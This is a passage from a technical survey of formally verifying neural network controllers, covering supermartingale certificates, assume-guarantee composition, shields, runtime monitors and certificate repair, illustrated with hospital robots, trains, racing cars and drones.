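The staircase has a value above 20, and the expected value falls by at least 0.04 at every distance in between. So the robot reaches the charger with probability at least 0.95, in at most 25 steps on average. The true probability is about 0.985. A certificate proves only a lower bound on this probability, and a different certificate may prove a higher bound for the same robot.

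We can also construct a certificate from the quantities it is meant to bound. We multiply the true probability of failure from each state by slightly more than 20 and add a small multiple of the expected number of remaining steps. In expectation, the first term stays constant and the second falls by a fixed amount at each step. If the true probability of failure at the start is below 0.05 and the expected time is bounded, a small enough multiple gives a valid certificate. Reinforcement learning already estimates such quantities as value functions, so they are natural candidates for a checker to verify. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) studies this connection.

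### Training and checking a certificate

For most systems nobody can write down a suitable V, so a neural network has to represent it. Training starts from a sample of states and adjusts the network wherever a condition fails. The checker then checks the conditions over the whole state space. If it finds a violation, that state and its neighbours go into the sample and training continues. Žikelić and colleagues use the procedure in three ways: to learn a policy from scratch together with its certificate, to verify an existing policy, and to improve a trained policy that does not yet meet its requirement.

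Verifying an existing policy is the least promising of these approaches if the policy was trained without regard to a proof. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) notes that such policies often fall short when the required probability is high, and engineers then have to retrain them without knowing what to change. Joint training uses violated conditions to adjust both the policy and the certificate. *Verification in the Loop* (2021) had already moved verification into the training loop for reach-avoid tasks and reported experiments with linear and neural controllers.

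The checker must cover infinitely many states with finitely many calculations, which it can do using Lipschitz constants. Suppose V changes by at most L per metre, and two states one metre apart lead to states at most K metres apart under the same disturbance. The expected decrease of V then changes by at most L(1 + K) per metre. If every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point, an expected decrease of at least ε + L(1 + K)τ at each grid point guarantees a decrease of at least ε at every state. The checker also needs an upper bound on the expected value of V at the next state, which is an average over all disturbances. It can divide the disturbances into small ranges, multiply the highest value of V on each range by the range's probability, and add the results.

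A higher required probability needs a finer grid. If the robot can start one metre from an unsafe state, V must rise from 1 to 20 within that metre, so L is at least 19. With K = 1 and a decrease at the grid points that exceeds ε by 0.2, no state may be more than about half a centimetre from a grid point along either axis. A floor of 10 by 10 metres then needs about 900,000 points. For p = 0.99, V must rise to 100, and the floor needs about 25 million points. Adding two state variables with the same range would raise the 900,000 to about 800 billion. A checker can avoid many of these points by using separate constants for each region, since V may be steep near the unsafe states and flat elsewhere, but the number of points still grows with the number of dimensions.

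*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) uses interval bound propagation for the check instead of Lipschitz constants. It deals with systems described by stochastic differential equations, in which the state drifts and random noise acts on it continuously. Continuous time has no next step, so the third condition limits the expected rate of change of V. Calculating this rate requires the first and second derivatives of the network as well as its output. The method covers tasks in which the system must reach a region, stay there and avoid unsafe states on the way. One example is an inverted pendulum under a neural controller.

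*Training with Hard Constraints* also works with stochastic differential equations. It guarantees a probability of success of at least 1 − 1/β for a level β, so β = 20 again gives a bound of 0.95.

These examples are small. The pendulum's state has two dimensions, its angle and angular velocity. The most similar control tasks in the 2025 verification competition had at most six state dimensions.

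### Certificates for general temporal specifications

A hospital robot that has to keep delivering needs a guarantee that it will make infinitely many visits, which a reach-avoid certificate does not provide. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) covers all omega-regular specifications, a class that includes every LTL formula. The method first combines the system with an automaton for the formula, as in a game. The certificate has a safety part and a liveness part.

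The safety part identifies a set of states that the system leaves with at most a given probability, say 0.05. The liveness part shows that, as long as the system stays in this set, it meets the recurring requirement with probability one. For the robot, the liveness part could be a function measuring the work left before the next delivery, which falls in expectation by a fixed amount at each step until a delivery is complete, when it may rise by a limited amount. Together, the two parts prove that the robot keeps making deliveries forever with probability at least 0.95.

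Both parts must refer to the same controller. A proof that the robot is safe if it waits and a proof that it delivers if it enters the hall do not together show that one controller achieves both. The automaton can cause the same problem because it may have to guess when an alarm has sounded for the last time, and both parts must use the same guess.

The conditions only have to hold at states the system can reach. Computing these states exactly is generally infeasible, so the certificate includes an invariant, a larger set that contains all of them. The functions may take any values outside the invariant, which makes training easier. But the checker must also confirm that the invariant contains every reachable state, because the proof is invalid if it misses one.

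A remaining theoretical issue is whether a type of certificate is complete, meaning that every system that meets its specification has a certificate of that type. If it is incomplete, a search can fail even with unlimited training and a perfect checker. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) addresses this issue for temporal specifications. Even when a certificate exists, a network of a given size may be unable to represent it, or training may not find it.

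### How certificates compare with finite abstractions

A certificate avoids most of the storage that an abstraction needs. On the pendulum grid that gave DARSY 4.8 billion possible transitions, the checker for a certificate would evaluate 40,000 inequalities, one for the action the policy chooses in each cell. It could check each cell independently, without storing how the cells are connected, and split only those where the result is unclear. But the number of cells still grows exponentially with the dimension, and a steep certificate may need a finer grid than the abstraction does. Training may also have to start over many times, whereas solving the game or the interval MDP is a predictable calculation.

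Once built, an abstraction is more flexible than a certificate. Its transitions can be reused for any specification, and the solver computes a strategy and a guarantee for every starting cell at once. A certificate applies to one specification and one policy, so if either changes, the checker has to run again and the certificate may need repair. However, a certificate suits policies that respond to the exact state, while the strategy from an abstraction usually gives the same command throughout a cell.

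The two approaches differ most when they fail. If the environment wins the game, the engineer can study its winning strategy. An interval MDP gives upper and lower bounds on the probability of success, so the engineer can tell whether the specification cannot be met or is still undecided.

A failed search for a certificate is much harder to interpret than a successful one. The policy may be unsafe, but the network may also be too small, the training may have stalled, or the grid may be too coarse. The checker returns the states where a condition fails, which shows where to train further. But these states do not prove that the system is unsafe, because the expected value of a badly chosen V can rise even at a safe state. Proving that a requirement cannot be met takes separate evidence, such as the strategies for the environment that NeuroSynt's network proposes and its model checker confirms.

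## Assumptions between components and how to monitor them

A certificate covers one controller and one model of its surroundings. A single proof for ten robots in a hospital, or for a car that switches to another neural network at every bend, would involve too many states to check. Engineers can instead prove one part at a time, using assumptions about the other parts. These assumptions must be consistent with one another in the design and hold during operation.

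### The assume-guarantee rule

Write ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ for the claim that component C guarantees G as long as its surroundings satisfy A. The simplest rule for combining two components is:

If ⟨true⟩ C₁ ⟨G⟩ and ⟨G⟩ C₂ ⟨φ⟩, then C₁ and C₂ together satisfy φ.

Suppose a computer now drives the hospital cart, and a light at each end of the corridor is on while the robot is inside. The cart's software, C₁, guarantees that the cart never enters the corridor while the light is on, and an engineer can prove this without knowing anything about the robot's program. In the game for the robot's controller, C₂, this guarantee removes the edge from v3 to v4, so the corridor vertex v3 now belongs to the winning region and the robot may use the corridor.

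This rule is sound because the cart's proof assumes nothing about the robot. If each component relies on the other, the argument is circular. For safety properties, it is still sound if each component is proved to keep its guarantee at every step as long as the other has kept its own at all earlier steps. If a guarantee were ever broken, there would be a first step at which this happened. Both components would have kept their guarantees until then, so a break at that step would contradict the proof of the component that caused it.

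The words "at all earlier steps" matter. Suppose the corridor is closed, and each of two robots enters it only if the other enters in the same step. Then the claim that each robot stays out as long as the other does is true of both, but they can still enter together.

Liveness properties are harder to handle because there is no first step at which a violation occurs. Suppose two robots stand at opposite ends of the corridor, each programmed to let the other go first. Both wait forever, even though each satisfies its guarantee that it will eventually cross if the other does.

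One remedy is to let one robot cross without waiting for the other. Another is to set deadlines, which turn the requirement into a safety property. Suppose robot A must cross within 20 steps and robot B within 10. If B is still waiting at step 10, it has missed its deadline, and A's delay doesn't justify this because A still has time to cross. A version of B that waits for A therefore fails its check, and the engineer discovers the deadlock before using the robots.

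### A separate network for each track segment

Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, avoided circular assumptions by dividing a task into successive stages. They simulated a small racing car on tracks made of five kinds of segment: straights, 90-degree turns and 120-degree turns, with the turns going either way. They trained one network for each kind. Every kind of segment has an entry region and an exit region, which are sets of positions, headings and speeds. The proof has two parts:

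- From every state in the entry region, the car reaches the exit region without touching a wall.
- Every state in the exit region leads directly into the entry region of the next segment, whichever kind that is.

Together, these conditions imply that the car never crashes and completes every segment. Completing every segment is a liveness property, but the argument is not circular, because the proof for each segment relies only on the segment before it. Five checks of the first kind and 25 of the second cover every track built from these pieces, including about 95 trillion tracks with 20 segments. Errors from bounding the car's motion do not build up over a lap, because each check starts from an entry region.

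An algorithm finds the regions from simulated runs. If a run from some state hits a wall, the entry region must exclude that state. If a run ends outside the current exit region, the exit region must grow to include its last state. The algorithm computes the smallest boxes that fit all such examples, and a closed-loop verification tool then checks those boxes. Ivanov and colleagues had to repeat the procedure three or four times with different reward functions before a controller passed.

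The car has no direct information about which segment it is on, so another network estimates this from laser distance measurements. The estimate can be wrong, for example at the start of a sharp turn, where the corner may be beyond the sensor's five-metre range and the segment looks straight. Ivanov and colleagues therefore verified the whole controller, including stretches where the wrong network steers. Their sensor model has 21 laser rays instead of the real sensor's 1,081, because the verification effort grows exponentially with the number of rays.

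### One shield per car

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) combines shields for components that run at the same time. In one example, ten cars drive in a line. The environment controls the front car, and each other car has its own policy, which chooses an acceleration once a second. The gap between neighbouring cars must stay between 0 and 200 metres.

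A single shield for all ten cars would have to track ten speeds and nine gaps. With 30 possible values for each of these 19 variables, it would have about 10²⁸ states. A shield for one car has to track only the car's own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them, which gives 27,000 states.

Brorholt and colleagues let each car's shield assume that the car behind will not cause a collision, which the shield of the car behind guarantees. Without this assumption, individual shields could not exist, because no car can stop the one behind from running into it, and a car damaged in a collision can no longer control its distance from the car in front. The last car has no car behind it, so the proofs start there and proceed forward, car by car. The cars do not need to communicate on the road.

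Computing each shield as a separate, small problem reduced the computation time from hours to seconds in two case studies. Ordering the agents so that each depends only on those before it also helps with training, because the agents can learn their policies one after another, each with few variables. In general, training them in sequence can miss the best joint behaviour.

The engineer has to supply the guarantees that connect the shields, since the method does not find them. The chain also depends on every car having a shield. If a human driver joins the middle of the line, the car in front of that driver loses its guarantee, and its own shield cannot restore it.

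### The weakest useful assumption

Every assumption excludes some behaviour of the environment from the guarantee. If we assume that the cart never blocks the hall, the robot can deliver, but the proof no longer applies once the cart stops there for a minute. In *Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Nayak (2026) looks for assumptions that exclude as little as possible. An assumption is permissive if it allows all cooperative behaviour of the other components that lets the controller meet its specification.

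The graph of the hospital floor has only six vertices, so one can find such an assumption by hand. The robot must never collide, and it must keep completing crossings.

1. Find the vertices from which the robot and the cart could achieve this if they cooperated. These are v1 to v5.
2. Mark every edge on which the environment can leave this set as unsafe. The only one is the edge from v5 to v6, where the cart hits the robot.
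3. Find where the environment can block progress forever. This is v2, so the edge from v2 to v1 becomes a live group. If the robot is in the hall infinitely often, the cart must let it through infinitely often.

These are the same marks that strategy templates use, but placed on the environment's edges. Every play in which the robot meets its requirement satisfies both conditions, so the assumption excludes no acceptable play. If the robot starts at v1, it needs only the live group, because it can stay out of the corridor. Nayak also uses co-live edges, which the environment may take only finitely often, and conditional live groups for parity games.

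Besides being weak, a useful assumption must be one that the environment can satisfy whatever the controller does. Suppose we assumed that the robot crosses infinitely often. A robot that never moves would make this assumption false, so the formula "if the assumption holds, the robot delivers" would be true even though the robot delivers nothing. The live group avoids this problem because it constrains the cart only if the robot keeps entering the hall.

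When there are several components, Nayak uses negotiation, in which each component's assumptions become requirements on the others and the algorithm repeatedly revises these contracts. In an application to robots that work with people, the robot asks for cooperation only when it needs it.

### Fallback controllers and monitors from proofs

Any of these assumptions may turn out to be false. A monitor is a program that checks them while the system runs and raises an alarm if one fails.

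The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, pairs an untrusted controller that performs well with a simple fallback controller that engineers have proved safe within some region of states. When the system gets close to the boundary of this region, a switch hands control to the fallback, no later than the last step from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. Safety remains guaranteed after the switch if the fallback's model and the measured state are correct, but progress usually isn't guaranteed. For example, a delivery robot that stops in a hallway may be safe but doesn't complete its delivery.

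The switching condition can come from a proof. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate this with a train that must stop before a point e. At least once every T seconds, its controller chooses between accelerating at rate A and braking at rate B. A theorem prover can show that the train never passes e if it accelerates only when

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e,

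where x is its position and v its speed. The left-hand side is the point where the train would stop if it accelerated for T seconds and then braked. The tool ModelPlex turns the proved model into a monitor that checks this inequality before each action, and the train brakes if the check fails. At 20 metres per second, with A and B both 1 m/s² and T one second, the train may accelerate only if it has at least 241 metres left. The check takes a few arithmetic operations, while the proof covers runs of any length.

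Such a monitor detects an unsafe action before the train carries it out, so the train stays safe as long as the model is right. Mitsch notes that monitors can also check whether the environment behaves as the model requires, for example whether the brakes achieve the rate B. This check is possible only after the environment has acted.

### When an alarm comes too late

Suppose the rails are wet and the brakes achieve only 0.7 m/s². With 241 metres left, the monitor lets the train accelerate for one second. The train is then travelling at 21 m/s with 220.5 metres left, exactly enough to stop on dry rails. It starts to brake, and the monitor soon detects that it is slowing too little. But at 0.7 m/s² the train needs 315 metres to stop, so it passes the stopping point by about 95 metres whatever the fallback does.

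A monitor can therefore prevent an accident only if it detects the violation while a safe action is still available. An engineer can check this in advance by solving the game again without the assumption. The alarm comes in time if the system is still in the winning region of this game whenever the alarm sounds. On the hospital floor, the cart is assumed to stay out of the corridor, and the first sign of a violation is the move to v4. This vertex lies outside the original winning region, so no fallback can guarantee safety after the alarm.

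A more detailed model shows how early the alarm has to sound. In this model, the corridor is 20 metres long, the robot drives at 1 metre per second in either direction, and the cart comes towards it at 1.5 metres per second. If the alarm sounds when the cart enters, the robot can back out only if it has covered less than about 13 metres. If the alarm sounds when the cart is still a little more than five metres outside, the robot can escape from anywhere in the corridor, by driving on if it is close to the far end and otherwise by backing out. Each second of delay in detection adds 1.5 metres to the distance at which the cart must be detected.

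The weakest assumption is often the hardest to monitor. On the hospital floor, one violation of the permissive assumption is the collision itself, and no finite observation can show that the cart has violated the live group. An engineer may therefore want to use a weak assumption in the proof and monitor a stronger one whose violation can be detected earlier. Perception errors can also go undetected. If the camera reports an empty corridor while the cart is inside, a monitor that relies on the same camera cannot detect the error.

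### Adaptive shields

Feng and colleagues rely less on alarms by starting with cautious bounds and relaxing them as measurements come in. In one example, the slope of the track changes a train's acceleration by an unknown amount f(x) at position x. The engineer supplies an upper limit F on this amount and a limit k on how much it can change per metre. At first the shield assumes the worst case F everywhere.

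Each noisy measurement ωᵢ, taken at a position xᵢ, then gives information about the slope nearby. The shield combines several measurements into the upper bound

f(x) ≤ Σ λᵢ(ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ|) + zσ√(Σ λᵢ²),

where the weights λᵢ add up to one and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The number z depends on the permitted probability of error, and is about 5.2 for one in ten million. If σ is 0.1 m/s², a single measurement needs an allowance of 0.52 m/s² for noise, while an average of 25 needs only 0.10. But more distant measurements increase the term with k, so using all of them is not always best.

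A learned inference policy can choose the weights and how much of a fixed error budget to allocate to each bound. It must choose without access to the measured values, because it could otherwise keep the favourable measurements and discard the rest. Under this restriction, a poor choice makes the shield more conservative than necessary but does not invalidate the proof. If the environment fits the model, the whole run is safe with probability at least one minus the total budget. After the budget runs out, the shield keeps its latest bounds.

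The experiments compared adaptive shields with unshielded policies and with shields that never update their bounds. The table gives the average reward after training.

| Task | No shield | Adaptive shield | Fixed shield | Crashes in training without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
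| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

No crashes occurred with either type of shield, and shielding added at most 15 percent to the computing time during training. The adaptive shield recovered much of the reward lost with the fixed one. The robot never learned to cross the river with the fixed shield, but with the adaptive one it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

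These shields work well for quantities that are unknown but constant. New measurements can only tighten the bounds on such a quantity. If the brakes weaken after measurements have shown that they are good, the shield keeps a bound that is now false, and the theorem no longer applies. A train with an adaptive shield could therefore handle rails that were wet from the start, if the initial bounds allowed for them, but not necessarily rain that begins halfway through the journey.

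### Monitoring and repairing certificates

A certificate gives a monitor more to check than the safety requirement alone. The monitor in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) raises an alarm whenever one of the certificate's conditions fails, even if the system is not yet in an unsafe state. Checking these conditions also helps with some requirements that no finite run can violate, such as eventually settling at a goal. The certificate for this requirement is a function that must keep decreasing until the system reaches the goal, and a monitor can check that it decreases from one observation to the next. An alarm means that the certificate no longer proves the system will meet its requirement, though the system may still do so.

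A second monitor estimates how soon the system could reach an unsafe state, or a state where the certificate fails, if it accelerated toward that state as hard as possible. In the example runs, the certificate warning came before the unsafe-region warning.

Yu and colleagues used the alarms to retrain both the policy and the certificate. In a simulation of a delivery drone among 1,024 others, this raised the share of time without a collision from 94.0 to 99.1 percent, compared with 96.6 percent when they retrained only on states where collisions had occurred. The drone was still in collision for about one second in each two-minute run, and one condition of the repaired certificate failed about nine percent of the time. Since the method has no model of the drone's dynamics, it gives no guarantee for the repaired policy, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

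Later monitors differ in what an alarm proves. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) formally checks the certificate on whole regions around the states the system encounters, and tests this monitor on a satellite rendezvous. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) collects statistical evidence against the certificate as the system runs, without needing a model of the dynamics. Gathering evidence takes time, so its experiments with a robot arm use a setting that raises the alarm early. Engineers can then stop the robot or use the recorded runs for repair.

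If a model of the dynamics is available, a repair can come with a new proof. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses failed verification attempts to find which actions need correcting and compiles the corrections into a small patch. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026), Lv, Wang and colleagues deal with obstacles that appear after deployment. They draw a box around the new obstacle and keep the old policy and barrier function outside it. Inside the box, they first adjust only the barrier function. If that fails, they also adjust the policy, and as a last resort they retrain both within the box.

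Whenever the system enters or leaves the box, the barrier function for the region it moves into must also be low enough after the crossing, relative to the other region's function just before it, to show that the system is still safe. The system may cross the border many times, so each region's proof relies on the other's. This circular reasoning is valid because the property being proved is safety and each crossing depends only on earlier steps.

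The method succeeded with all five new obstacles on four benchmarks, while retraining from scratch failed in most cases. Where retraining succeeded, the local repair was 17.3 times faster on average. The repaired policies earned 16.2 percent less reward than the originals.

Lv and colleagues assume that the perception system has identified the obstacle correctly. The repair then takes tens of seconds on average, during which the old certificate does not cover the obstacle. A robot already moving towards the obstacle needs a safe way to stop and wait, and must detect the obstacle early enough to do so.
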